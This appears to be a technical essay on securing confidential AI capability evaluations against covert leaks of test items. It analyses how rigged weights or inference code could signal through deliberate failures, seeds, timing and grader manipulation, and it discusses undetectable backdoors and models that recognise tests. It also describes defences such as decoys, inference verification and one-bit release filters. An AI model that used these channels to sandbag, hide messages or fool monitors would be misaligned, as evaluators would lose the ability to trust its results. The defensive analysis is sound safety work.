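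Activations could also carry far more data than scores. A single record of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, more than three times the 20,000-bit limit for 200 answers of 100 tokens at one bit per token. An evaluator should therefore analyze activations inside the enclave or make sure nobody else receives them. With that precaution, deeper access would probably help the evaluator on balance, because it would allow the kind of probes Westphal and colleagues used to find hidden secrets in a model's activations.

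### Evaluations between rival states

AVERI could accept some uninspected code because its partner was willing. A company caught training a commercial model to leak test items would risk losing customers and damaging its reputation. A state that did the same to a rival would risk less and might consider the information worth the embarrassment. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review already take most of the effort in these evaluations. Rival states would have to examine each other's code with much greater suspicion.

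Keeping the results from the tested party would also be harder. If a treaty bans models with certain capabilities, the tested state will want to know whether its model passed and, if not, on what evidence. An evaluator could refuse to answer, but an honest state would then have no way to contest a mistaken finding. Any evidence the evaluator offers becomes part of the release. The tested state may also insist on inspecting the results before they leave the enclave, in case they contain its secrets.

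Better hardware would not change this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a device that would guarantee each side that the other learns only "the ultimate result of the evaluation", but that result can itself carry covert data.

Current hardware also cannot yet give that guarantee between states. Scher and Thiergart estimated that enclave evaluations for international agreements were one to four years away and might need new AI chips. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology behind enclaves makes attacks harder but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. The risk from hardware leaks would be greatest if the machine were in the state whose model was being tested.

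The two states would also have to agree on whose chips to use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makes of enclave, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This would help both states believe the result. But the evaluator would have to load its test items into every enclave, including one built by the state it is testing, and a flaw in any of them could expose the whole test.

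## Detecting a channel by comparing the model with its declared behavior

An evaluator can look for a leak in a model's behavior, even though nobody can yet find one by reading the weights. The tested party usually declares how its model behaves by describing it in writing, offering it through a public service or pointing to an earlier version. If the model's behavior differs from this declaration on certain test items, the difference may be a signal to a receiver.

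The natural technique is differential testing, which means giving two systems the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. It works only if the second system, the reference, does not contain the leaking rule. For example, if both models fail every question about power grids, the test will show no difference between them on those questions.

### Three possible references

If the tested party offers the model to the public, the evaluator can send the same questions to the public service and to the copy in the enclave. A mismatch could mean that the tested party prepared a special version for the test. The evaluator can use retired items and other harmless questions for this, but not the secret items, because the service would reveal them to the tested party. The comparison would therefore miss a rule about a subject that the evaluator had to keep secret. It would also miss any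 rule that the tested party had put into the public model.

Honest services can also differ from the model they claim to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the model Kimi K2, in which the model's tool use at some companies was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference copy. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A mismatch is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of cheating.

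An earlier version of the model is a better reference in that the evaluator can run both versions in the enclave on the secret items themselves, since neither version's answers have to leave. The earlier version is most useful if an attestation recorded its hash before the tested party had any reason to prepare for this test. The comparison can then expose a rule that the tested party added later, but honest retraining also changes many answers, which makes such a rule harder to identify.

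The third option is to run the same weights on secret items and on decoys, which are questions that resemble the secret items but contain nothing sensitive, and compare the results. This requires no second model. A model that fails every question about power grids should also fail a harmless one about how operators match supply to demand. If the model reacts only to the secret items, it should score lower on them than on the decoys. The comparison is informative only if the two sets are equally hard.

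### Eight failures within the noise

Comparing total scores is the simplest kind of differential testing, and it misses a lot. Suppose the reference and the tested model each answer 200 items with 80% accuracy, and the two runs are independent, for instance because they use different items. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the scores typically varies by chance, is

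√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. Eight deliberate failures lower the score by at most four points, so they fit within the ordinary noise. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would notice such a drop only about one time in four. Noticing it four times in five would take about 1,300 items in each run.

There are about 55 trillion ways to choose eight items from 200, so the choice could carry at most 45.6 bits, enough to identify two questions on a list of a million. But only a model that had read the whole test could choose the eight items together, and its ordinary mistakes would hide some of the message. For a stateless model that deliberately fails 4% of items, the formula for a channel with one-sided errors gives about 18 bits over the whole test.

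The receiver can use these bits only if the release includes results for individual items, because in a total score the same noise hides the signal from both sides.

### Comparing the same items

Using the same items in both runs removes much of the noise, because an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. Suppose the evaluator knows from repeated trials that two honest runs disagree on about eight of the 200 items, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.4 points instead of four. A net loss of eight answers is almost three standard errors, which noise alone would produce about once in 400 comparisons.

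If the runs were fully deterministic, two unmodified copies of a model would always give the same answers, so one changed answer would prove that the systems differed. The evaluator could also read the items whose answers changed and look for a common subject.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, even when it always chooses the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that ran one input through a large model 1,000 times in this way and got 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of addition depends partly on how many other requests the machine is handling. A rounding difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

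On fixed hardware, special versions of the underlying calculations remove most of this variation, so a checker can test whether two outputs are identical. An enclave suits this method well because the harness controls the workload and can run both models on the same machine.

The evaluator can reasonably demand exact agreement only when both copies are supposed to have the same weights. An earlier version has different weights, so the evaluator has to interpret the changes. An honest update might correct 14 wrong answers and introduce six new errors. If the tested party adds eight deliberate errors, there are 14 corrections and 14 new errors, so an evaluator who compares only the total scores will see no change.

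The topics of the spoiled answers may also be evidence of a channel. If the test has ten topics with 20 items each, and all eight deliberate failures concern one topic, at least eight of the 14 spoiled answers fall in that topic. If the spoiled answers were scattered at random, eight or more would fall in a single topic in only about one test in 20,000. Legitimate new training can also make a model worse at one topic, so a cluster is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a leak. Deliberate failures spread across many topics would leave no cluster.

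An evaluator doesn't control a public service's hardware, so it needs a method that tolerates small rounding differences, such as the one developed by Karvonen and colleagues. They give the service and a trusted copy of the model the same seed, the number that determines the models' random choices, and over 98% of tokens then match. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost without error that a service had rounded its weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory. A service that ran noticeably different weights should be at least as easy to detect.

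If the tested party won't let an outsider set the seed, the evaluator can ask the service to always choose the most likely token, which requires no seed. Karvonen and colleagues also describe statistical tests from other groups that need neither a seed nor this setting. One test takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answer ranks among the copy's as chance would predict. Such tests compare overall patterns of wording, so they leave more room for a hidden message than a check with a shared seed does.

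### How many decoys are enough

Suppose the evaluator runs 300 decoys and the model behaves as declared on every one. If a hidden rule affected 1% of such items, the chance of missing it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that any hidden rule affects no more than about 1% of items like these. In a 200-item test, 1% is two items, and those could be the most important ones.

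The table shows how many decoys without a deviation are needed to rule out different rates.

| Share of items affected | Decoys for 95% confidence | Decoys for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures assume that the evaluator can recognize a deviation in a single answer. If the model normally gets 20% of the decoys wrong, one more wrong answer is weak evidence of a deviation. Very easy decoys help, because a capable model should get nearly all of them right. A reliable reference model also helps, because the evaluator can then compare answers one by one.

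An evaluator can find a narrow rule more efficiently by writing a dozen decoys for each topic its test covers than by using random decoys. In the example with 20 sections, this would take 240 decoys. A rule against all power-grid questions would then make the model fail all twelve grid decoys, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The evaluator doesn't have to search every possible topic, because a rule can reveal something about this test only if it makes the model behave differently depending on what the test contains.

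The rule could be narrower than a topic, though. A tested party that wanted to know about one weakness in one brand of control equipment might train the model to react only to that. The evaluator would then need a decoy about the same weakness, and it might be impossible to write one that was both harmless and realistic. In that case, the evaluator could keep the decoy as secret as the real items. The evaluator should also keep the decoy results private, since a list of decoy scores by topic would reveal the test's topics.

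### Models that recognize a test

Decoys fail if the model can tell them from real items. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a study of a related ability, in which language models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use well above chance, even when the prompts were not explicitly identified as tests. Other studies it cites found that models could hide abilities during a test, or behave well until a particular cue appeared.

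Santos-Grueiro argues that no finite amount of testing can separate a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because both give the same answers during the test. He also derives an upper limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and other situations. This limit depends on how much the model's internal state reveals about whether it is being tested.

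In a confidential evaluation, the model would have to distinguish decoys from secret items. Both reach it through the same harness, so this is harder than telling a test from a real conversation. An evaluator can make it harder still by having the same people write both sets in the same format. Decoys copied from published exams would be a poor choice because the model may have seen them in training.

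Santos-Grueiro also tried training models to ignore cues that they were being tested. The training reduced the unwanted behavior in his experiments but worked unevenly across models, and he does not claim it removes the problem. An evaluator could not apply this training to a rival's weights without the rival's help. He recommends supplementing behavioral tests with checks of the model's internals, such as activation probes.

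### A new model without a reference

The evaluator has much less to compare when a model is not yet public and has no earlier version. The tested party can supply a written description, but a statement such as "about 80% accuracy on cybersecurity questions" gives little information about the model's answer to any one question. The tested party also risks nothing by giving a false description unless the evaluator can check it.

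Other companies' models can serve as a rough reference. If ten of them score about as well on section 14 as on the rest of the test, a model that scores zero there and 80% elsewhere looks suspicious. But a model might produce the same result because its company kept texts about grid attacks out of the training data for safety reasons. The evaluator could not tell whether the gap came from this filtering or was a deliberate signal, and either way it would reveal the section's topic to the company.

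The evaluator should therefore ask the company about the model's weak spots before the test. A company that says "our model refuses questions about power grids" has warned the evaluator that the score for such a section will identify it. The evaluator can then leave that score out of the release. If the model shows a weakness that the company didn't declare, the evaluator has a discrepancy to investigate.

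In a first evaluation, the evaluator may have only decoys and comparisons between topics to work with. The evaluator can at least keep the attested hash of the weights and ask the tested party to preserve the weights, so that the next version can be compared with this one. But if the first version already contains a leaking rule, that rule will look normal in every later comparison with it.

### Checking the software that runs the model

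The inference code could also alter the output, especially if the tested party has hidden part of that code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check for this. It considers an attacker who has taken over an AI company's server and tries to steal the model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers to users.

Their check, called inference verification, relies on the fact that a computer's random choices are repeatable if one knows the seed.

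1. For each new token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest sum.
2. A trusted log records the prompt, the answer and the seed.
3. A separate, trusted server selects some of the answers at random. It feeds each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and regenerates the random numbers from the seed. Because the text already exists, the server can process all its tokens at once, which is several times faster than writing them.
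4. For each token, the server estimates how likely honest software would have been to choose it with that seed. It flags tokens that are too unlikely.

This limits how much information an attacker can hide without detection. If the check would accept *A*ₜ different tokens at position *t*, the attacker can hide at most log₂ *A*ₜ bits there. The limit for the whole answer is the sum over all positions:

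hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ *A*ₜ.

At most positions only one token is acceptable, so the attacker can hide nothing there. In the experiments, rounding differences made more than one token acceptable at about 2% of positions. If each of these positions allowed two tokens, an attacker could hide about 0.02 bits per token on average. For 200 answers of 100 tokens each, this would lower the limit from 20,000 bits to about 400. Rinberg and colleagues call the two-token assumption a simplification and warn that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions.

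Tests of the method used four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 real user prompts. On the largest model, the method cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 1% and its list of contributions puts it at 0.01%.

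The method works only if the log and the checking server are trustworthy and the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check. The attacker also must not be able to choose the seeds, because they could try many and pick one that happens to produce the desired message. In an evaluation, the harness should therefore generate the seeds after the tested party has committed to its weights.

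Inference verification could help in a case like the Google DeepMind trial, where the evaluator accepted code that it had not inspected. A checking program can be simpler than the main program because it doesn't have to be fast. The evaluator could read the checking program and use it to recheck a random sample of the answers inside the enclave. This would still be difficult if the model's design were a trade secret, because readable code would reveal it.

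Replaying a query confirms that the weights produced the output but does not show why, so the check cannot detect weights deliberately trained to produce wrong answers. If the tested party trained the model to answer questions about power grids incorrectly, the trusted server will run the same weights, get the same wrong answer and approve it. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in a footnote. Their scheme does not help when a model gives away its weights as part of its intended behavior.

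Stronger proof would not change this, because a proof that the model ran correctly would be just as valid for weights that leak information. Karvonen and colleagues cite a cryptographic system that can produce such a proof, but it takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that testing can show a model has no hidden behavior. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can create some backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

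For example, a bank might hire an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor and sell applicants a way to trigger it, such as changing the last digits of the amount they ask for. The bank could test the model on thousands of ordinary applications without noticing the backdoor.

Their first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It treats part of each input as a digital signature, much like those in the missile plan. The model contains the public key for checking signatures, and the trainer keeps the secret key for making them. An ordinary input has no valid signature, so the model handles it normally. The trainer can slightly change any input to include one, and the model then gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on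 which the altered model differs from the original.

This proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to differential testing even when the tester has the honest original model. Someone who examines the weights could still notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But the proof covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer and random features, which are very different from large language models.

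Neither construction applies directly to a leak of test items. Both need inputs that someone with the secret key has altered, and such inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The evaluator writes the test items and will not add the tested party's signature to them. A rule that leaks test items has to react to the evaluator's own questions, so the evaluator already has examples that trigger it but may lack a reliable reference to show that the reaction is abnormal.

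The tested party could still supply a trigger if it controls any of the text that surrounds each item, such as the standing instructions at the start of every prompt. The model might then follow its leaking rule only inside the harness and behave normally in public. It would help if the evaluator wrote that text and kept it short. Decoys should also have exactly the same surrounding text as the secret items, since the model might otherwise behave normally on the decoys.

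*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the 2022 results to neural networks whose owners have scrambled the code to protect trade secrets. It also defines undetectable backdoors for language models, using techniques for hiding messages in text. Scrambling the code relies on a form of cryptography that is still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026).

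Choudhary and colleagues brought the second construction closer to practice by planting backdoors in ordinary image classifiers and adding random noise to the weights to hide the change. On a standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and the models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Across nine combinations of models and image sets, three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

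The proof compares the altered model with an honest model with similar noise added. An evaluator who had the original weights could easily see that they had changed, but not whether the change contained a backdoor. Comparing the weights with an earlier version may therefore reveal no more about a backdoor than inspecting the current weights alone. The drop in accuracy might be easier to notice, though any lower-quality update could cause it.

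In an October 2026 reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko gives defenders some hope against backdoors that reach a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such training teaches the model the trigger rule from examples, so anyone with the same number of labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples could not have entered the model this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument, since no backdoor both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

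This helps an evaluator only modestly. The tested party controls the whole training process, so it can write a rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof covers neither. The defender also needs examples correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers. An evaluator who had them would already have detected the backdoor and would only be working out its exact rule.

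A user may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. The program never receives *x* and *y* together, so it cannot be rigged to give a wrong answer for that particular sum. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

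The proofs apply to tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linearity. A question about power grids has no obvious equivalent of *x* + *u*. Even if it did, the evaluator would be testing the model together with the correction procedure, and the result might not describe the model the tested party deploys.

### Inspection before and after release

An evaluator can look for suspicious patterns before anything leaves the enclave, or keep a record and examine it later. Rinberg and colleagues discuss both options for weight theft. A company can hold back each answer until it passes the check, generating a new one if it fails, or it can send answers immediately, log them and investigate suspicious users or machines afterwards.

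Later inspection works fairly well against the theft of weights because the thief needs an enormous amount of data. If the thief could take 3% of the model in a week, a company that notices after a week can still prevent most of the loss. Leaking test items takes far less data, since 20 bits may identify a question and a single bit may reveal that a topic is on the test. The evaluator cannot take back the release once a receiver has seen it.

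Inspecting the release before it leaves the enclave is therefore much safer for the current test. The evaluator can examine the full answers, run the decoys and compare versions. If section 14 looks abnormal, the evaluator can withhold that section's score or release only the overall result.

Simply regenerating the answers would not help against dishonest weights, because the same rule would produce the same failures. It could make things worse if the tested party saw how many attempts the run needed.

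Withholding results can also leak information. If the evaluator normally releases section scores and holds back only those that look suspicious, the receiver learns almost as much from a missing score for section 14 as from a zero. A complaint such as "your model behaved strangely on one section" has the same effect. The evaluator can reduce this problem by setting the report format beforehand and releasing section scores only if every section passes inspection. The tested party then learns at most that something failed, although a model could deliberately cause a failure to send one bit.

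Even an honest tested party may also distrust prior inspection, because a rival state acting as evaluator could claim to have found a covert channel whenever the model did better than that state wanted. To prevent this, the parties can agree on the checks and thresholds in advance and let the harness apply them automatically. But the tested party would then know the thresholds and could train the model to keep its deviations below them.

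Later inspection is still worthwhile because some leaks become visible only across several releases. If twenty versions each fail a different part of a candidate list, each may look normal on its own. An evaluator who keeps every answer can check whether the failed items form an unlikely pattern across versions, and can retire those items if they do. The prospect of this review may also deter a company, particularly if it cannot predict which results the evaluator will examine, but a state that needs the information only once has less reason to worry about discovery a year later.

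## Limiting what the model can influence

An evaluator who cannot tell whether the weights contain a rule for leaking information can still limit what such a rule could affect. The harness determines what the model receives, how long it runs, how its answers become results and who gets those results. The two parties agree on the harness in advance, so the evaluator can ask for strict limits in every evaluation without accusing anyone of cheating.

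### Before and during the answer

The harness should give the model fresh memory for every item, which stops it from combining several results into one longer message. Clearing the conversation is not enough, because inference software stores earlier text to save time and hidden code could keep a counter or a file. The safest approach is to restart the software from its attested copy before each item. Items can also affect each other when the software processes several at once, because batch size can change how numbers round. Running one item at a time prevents this but is slow. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the AI company DeepSeek has published calculations whose results do not depend on the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed.

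Drawing a new secret item order for each run prevents an item's position from carrying information. Suppose the tested party hosts the enclave and notices that the seventh answer took unusually long. If the order were fixed, it could compare the timing of the seventh answer across many versions of its model, but a new order puts a different question in seventh place each time.

The model can also influence the order of the results by taking longer over some answers, if the harness runs items in parallel and records each result as it arrives. The order of 200 results could carry up to 1,245 bits. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for the messages that AI agents send, which closes a similar channel in batches of images by sorting the images by hash. A harness can likewise sort test results by random labels.

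The evaluator's side of the harness should also choose the random seeds. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) hid a 32-bit message in the seed without changing the model or its word probabilities. A receiver with the same model tried all 2³² possible seeds and kept the one that fitted the text. When the receiver knew the prompt, it recovered the seed from 300 tokens with up to 100% accuracy, in about 34 seconds on one AI chip. Without the prompt, it needed 600 to 800 tokens for nearly perfect recovery.

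The weights do not determine the seed, so this attack requires rigged inference code, which is a real possibility if the tested party has hidden some of its code. The inference verification described earlier can check that the software used the harness's seeds, but it has to tolerate rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates from Rinberg and colleagues' results that about 0.1 bits per token can still leak. For 200 answers of 100 tokens each, that is 2,000 bits. The earlier figure of 400 bits assumes that each doubtful position allows only two tokens.

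*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a check that can run after every answer without accumulating false alarms. The check failed to detect some attacks within 250 answers when they sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. A 200-item test would end before that, and at 0.03 bits per token its answers could carry 600 bits.

The harness should keep the seeds secret from the tested party too. Someone with the weights and the seeds could run the model on a list of candidate questions and see which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary mistakes would no longer hide deliberate ones, and the 0.62 bits per item calculated earlier for a model with 80% accuracy could rise to one. Always choosing the most likely token has the same drawback, because it makes the model's mistakes predictable even without a seed.

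If the model can only choose from listed options, it cannot hide information in its wording. The harness can compare the model's scores for the letters A to D and take the highest, so the model writes no text. Each choice carries at most two bits, compared with 100 bits for a free answer of 100 tokens. Deliberate failure also becomes slightly less reliable, because the model cannot give a nonsense answer and may pick the right option by accident if it does not know which one is right.

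For free-form answers, the harness can fix the length instead. Duddu and He make their model generate the same number of tokens whatever the answer, then remove the padding before grading. This prevents the model from signaling through output length and largely prevents it from signaling through running time or the bill. Small differences in speed remain, so the harness should wait until a fixed time to release the results. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of a timing channel open, while sending at a constant rate closed it.

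### From answers to results

The harness should score refusals, errors and timeouts as wrong answers. If it releases separate totals for right answers, wrong answers, refusals and technical failures on a 200-question test, there are 1,373,701 possible combinations, which can carry up to 20.4 bits. If refusals and failures count as wrong answers, there are only 201 possible results, and the limit falls to 7.65 bits.

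Under this rule, a model could appear harmless in tests of dangerous capabilities by refusing everything. The harness should therefore withhold a "pass" if too many answers are refusals or failures.

With only a single code, the tested party's engineers also lose the error messages they would use to fix problems. They can do most of that work beforehand on the mock versions that Trask and colleagues allow, because they can safely see every error that occurs on invented items.

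The safest grader is a short program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. Free-text answers must be graded by a person or a language model. The tested party should not supply that model, because it would receive the answer key as well as the item and could contain a leaking rule of its own. An independent grader is better, but the tested model might still influence it, for example by writing an instruction to award full marks. If the tested party knows which grader the evaluator uses, it can practice influencing it in advance. The evaluator can make this harder by choosing the grader at random from several models for each run.

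Fresh random labels can keep the receiver from telling which result belongs to which item. A shuffled list of 130 right and 70 wrong answers then contains no more information about the test than the number 130, so shuffling lowers the limit for item-by-item results from 200 bits to 7.65. This works only if the list contains nothing else. If it also gives the length of each answer, the receiver may be able to recognize the same items from one release to the next.

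Coarse rounding reduces the limit further, and the evaluator loses little useful information. Chance already moves the score by almost three percentage points, so decimals mean very little. Rounding to the nearest ten points leaves 11 possible scores, which can carry at most 3.46 bits.

The evaluator can still receive the full answers, as it did in the Gemini trial, and study them in detail without leaking anything, provided that nothing derived from them reaches the tested party.

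### A release of fixed size

Each of these constraints closes a known channel. To limit unknown channels as well, the harness can end with a filter, a short deterministic program that reduces everything the model has done to one of a fixed number of results and releases it at a fixed time. If the only results are "pass" and "fail", the log₂ *N* bound limits the release to one bit. This limit holds even if the model retains every item, the inference code is malicious and the grader makes mistakes, as long as nothing leaves the enclave except through the filter.

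The filter must always produce a result, because if the model can crash the harness, a missing result becomes a third possible outcome and raises the limit to 1.58 bits. Metere points out that an AI agent can always leak one bit by sending or withholding a message. His monitor blocks a message if one of its active filters breaks down. This is sensible for an agent, but in an evaluation the tested party would notice the missing release. The filter should therefore run separately from the model and release "fail" if it has no valid score by the deadline.

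A 2026 design uses a similar filter to limit what an AI auditor can reveal. Two parties who don't trust each other sign a plan that lists every prompt and piece of code. An openly available language model then runs in an enclave and answers the agreed questions about private data, such as what share of a customer's conversations concern work. Ordinary code checks the answer before release and can reduce it to a single bit.

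The auditor design relies on its model to judge the data faithfully, and both sides can examine that model because its weights are public. In a confidential evaluation, the model is what the evaluator is testing, so the evaluator can't assume it is honest. The one-bit limit still holds because it depends only on the filter, but the evaluator may misinterpret the bit, since a dishonest model can fail the test on purpose, either to appear less capable or to send a signal.

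Clearing the memory is still worthwhile under a one-bit limit. A model that had read the whole test could pass if a particular question appeared and fail otherwise, which would tell the tested party whether the test included that question. A stateless model can affect the verdict only through its total score, and a single question rarely changes whether that score is high enough to pass.

### A budget for repeated runs

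The limit applies to each run, so twenty pass-or-fail verdicts on the same items could together carry 20 bits, enough to identify one question on a list of a million. In the auditor design, a continuing audit might report one bit a week. If an evaluator tested a new version of a model on the same items every week, the verdicts could carry 52 bits in a year, enough to identify two questions.

An evaluator should therefore limit the total number of bits released about each set of items and stop releasing results at that limit. Ten bits would allow ten pass-or-fail verdicts, two scores rounded to the nearest ten points, or one exact total. At worst, they would raise the receiver's chance of guessing a particular question from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

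The budget has to apply to the test items rather than to each model, because otherwise the tested party could get more runs by submitting slightly altered copies under new names. Failed runs and repeats also count against the budget if the tested party learns anything from them. If it resubmits exactly the same weights, the evaluator can repeat the earlier verdict, which reveals nothing new.

Enforcing the cap is fairly easy, because nothing runs until the evaluator approves the code and sends in the items. Refusing further tests when the budget runs out is harder. A company that releases updates every few weeks will want each one tested, so the evaluator needs enough new items to replace the old ones, or must stop telling the company the results.

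### Rewriting and filtering free text

An evaluator that wants to publish some of the model's answers, for instance as examples in a report, could first have another model check or rewrite them. Evidence suggests this can help against some attacks, but none of it comes from a model whose maker trained it to leak.

Duddu and He measured how often models revealed secrets from private data when users tried to extract them. They used three tasks, including answering questions about a private document, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first applied the retraining described earlier, then added the monitor and a paraphraser that rewrote any answer the monitor flagged. The table gives the share of outputs that revealed a secret, word for word or in paraphrase. Each range covers all nine combinations of task and model.

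| Type of query | Original models | After retraining | With monitor and paraphraser added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized attacks | 49–100% | 4–23% | 0–4% |
| Requests to describe or spell out a secret | 15–100% | 10–89% | 1–5% |

The monitor and paraphraser were especially useful against requests to describe or spell out a secret. In one case, retraining raised this kind of leakage from 67% to 89%, and the two filters then reduced it to 5%.

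Duddu and He call their figures a lower bound because they used an automatic tool to label secrets and did not measure leaks of anything it overlooked. In a separate check, the monitor missed between 2% and 25% of the real leaks, depending on the task and model.

The attackers in this study optimized their queries against the defense, and in one experiment they also tried to evade the monitor. Duddu and He report that this evasion attempt was ineffective against the retrained models. An evaluator cannot assume the same result when the attacker controls the weights as well as the queries.

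Metere's monitor covers more hiding places. It removes invisible characters, standardizes spacing and punctuation, replaces synonyms with a standard word and limits when messages leave. Metere wrote 15 encoders, programs that hide bits in text, timing, images or sound, and measured how much a receiver could recover after filtering. With every filter active, 14 of the encoders' channels had no measurable capacity left. The other channel hid bits in the average brightness of each image, and the monitor could only limit it to three bits per image in its standard setting.

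The default settings were much weaker. Filters that might damage legitimate messages only raised an alarm, so channels based on spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of text kept their full capacity. However, the monitor flagged these channels every time.

These results are weak evidence about models trained to leak. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor, and nearly all of the encoders used fixed methods that the filters were designed to remove. The synonym filter replaces known alternatives, but the models that Meier and colleagues trained used a code covering the whole vocabulary. Having a language model rewrite the entire message might work better against such a code, but Metere left this filter out of the benchmark because its output varies from run to run.

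Only the image tests included an attacker who adapted to the defense. When the filter destroyed the lowest bit of each color value, this attacker moved the message to the next bit and recovered all of it. A stronger filter stopped that, but Metere acknowledges that the attacker could move the message up another bit.

Rewriting can also create a new carrier, because it changes the running time. In Duddu and He's system, the monitor took 8.6 seconds per answer, and the paraphraser added 29.4 seconds when the monitor found a leak. A model could trigger the paraphraser on purpose for certain topics, and anyone who saw the total running time could estimate how often it had done so. Running the paraphraser on every answer would prevent this but add considerable running time.

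Even perfect rewriting would not stop a model from using its score to convey information, because a faithful paraphrase of a wrong answer is still wrong. Rewriting is therefore useful mainly for text that the evaluator intends to publish. If there are only a few examples, staff could also describe the answers in their own words, which would probably be safer.

### The cost to the test

Restricted answers work well for multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but they are a poor way to measure what a model can do. A model that picks the right option in a question about hacking may be unable to break into a real network. To test that skill, the model has to write commands, see the results and try again, perhaps for hundreds of steps, keeping its memory throughout.

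Fixing the size of the release harms the quality of the test much less than restricting the model's answers. The model can work freely inside the enclave while the filter reports only whether the model reached the target. A model can also write out its reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, and the harness can extract the final letter. An evaluator who wants to preserve the quality of the test should therefore restrict the release first, and restrict the model's answers only if the release has to be more detailed.

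Fixing the length of answers is expensive for long tasks. If most answers take 1,000 tokens but a few need 20,000, the evaluator must either pay for 20,000 tokens every time or cut the longest answers short. Truncation would make the model look less capable than it is, a serious error in a test of dangerous capabilities.

Finding out the most a model can do usually takes several attempts, in which evaluators try different prompts and tools, read the failures and adjust. If only the evaluator sees the answers, these attempts use none of the bit budget, although the tested party may still learn something from the running time if it hosts the machine. But the tested party's engineers, who know the model best, then cannot look at failed attempts and suggest improvements.

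A bare verdict is also hard to dispute. A company that receives only "fail" cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, the answer key is wrong or the harness has a bug. Between rival states, the tested side may suspect that the evaluator chose unfair items. Duddu and He propose an enclave that signs hashes of the weights, the inputs and the output. The tested party could then confirm that the verdict came from the agreed model and from items the evaluator had fixed in advance, but not that those items were fair.

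In the auditor design, a party can appeal a result by submitting a correction or asking a further question, which the enclave checks under the same signed rules. A public log records the appeals, including failed ones, so that nobody can secretly keep appealing until one succeeds. In a confidential evaluation, each appeal would release more information about the items and would have to count against the same bit budget. An evaluator could reserve a few bits for appeals from the start, or agree with the tested party on a neutral expert who may read the items, though rival states might find it difficult to agree on one.

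### The 200-item test with every constraint

The table shows the constraints applied one after another to a test of 200 questions with four options each. The tested party is assumed to see the release but learn nothing from the running time, the bill or the hardware.

| What the tested party sees | Limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Free answers of 100 tokens, at one bit per token | 20,000 |
| Chosen options, with separate codes for refusals, errors and timeouts | 561 |
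| Chosen options, with one code for all three | 464 |
| Right or wrong for each item | 200 |
| The same results, shuffled and without stable labels | 7.65 |
| Score rounded to the nearest ten points | 3.46 |
| Pass or fail | 1 |

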